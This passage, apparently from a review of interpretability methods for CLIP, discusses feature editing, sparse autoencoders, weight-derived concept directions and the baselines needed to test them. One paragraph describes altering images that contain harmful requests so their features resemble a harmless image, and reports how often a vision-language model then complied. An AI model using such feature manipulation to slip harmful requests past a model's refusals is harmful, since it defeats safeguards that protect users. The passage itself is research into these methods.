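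Ordinary classifiers can't process the edited features, so the researchers measured how similar the features were to reference vectors for "female" and "male". The result shows that this similarity depends on the image features as a group, but it doesn't show that any one feature represents a concept that another model uses.

A second experiment measured the output of a separate vision-language model. The researchers took harmless-looking images that contained harmful requests and altered them so that selected CLIP features matched those of a harmless image. Each group of selected features was the same size. The model complied 80% of the time with the original images, 65% after random features were matched, 50% after image features, 30% after cross-modal features and 25% after text features. This is better evidence of an effect on behaviour, although the round percentages may reflect a small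 number of test cases. A third experiment, on Stable Diffusion 2, blended groups of features from a picture of a horse into the prompt's vector, but the only evidence it provides is a set of example images.

*From Weights to Concepts* takes directions from CLIP's weights instead of its embeddings. Breaking down the matrices that determine what each attention head adds to the vector gives 4,096 directions in the last four layers of one CLIP model. The method describes each direction with a few words from a large vocabulary. GPT-5-mini then rates from 1 to 5 how closely each description relates to backgrounds or locations, and the method switches off every direction that scores 3 or more.

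In Waterbirds, a collection of bird photographs, the background can mislead a classifier. If CLIP relies on the directions associated with the background, switching them off should improve accuracy most for birds on unusual backgrounds. The baseline is to switch off the same number of random directions of similar strength.

#### The same baselines

Many of the objections to clusters also apply to sparse features. An autoencoder returns a list of features for whatever vectors it receives, just as k-means returns k groups. Features can track watermarks, caption templates or the source hospital, and people can find patterns along random directions. Agreement between seeds doesn't rule out these problems, just as agreement between repeated UMAP runs doesn't. Papadimitriou and colleagues partly address this by varying the mix of images and texts, and the most active features stayed fairly stable.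 However, new mixes drawn from the same collection can share its artifacts.

Directions from the weights avoid some of these problems because they don't depend on a set of test photographs. Their names still come from a vocabulary and a language model, so they need the same blind naming tests as clusters. For sparse features, a researcher can also train an autoencoder on vectors from an untrained network and have people judge how meaningful both sets of features are, without knowing which is which. If the two sets seem equally meaningful, the names aren't evidence of what the model learned.
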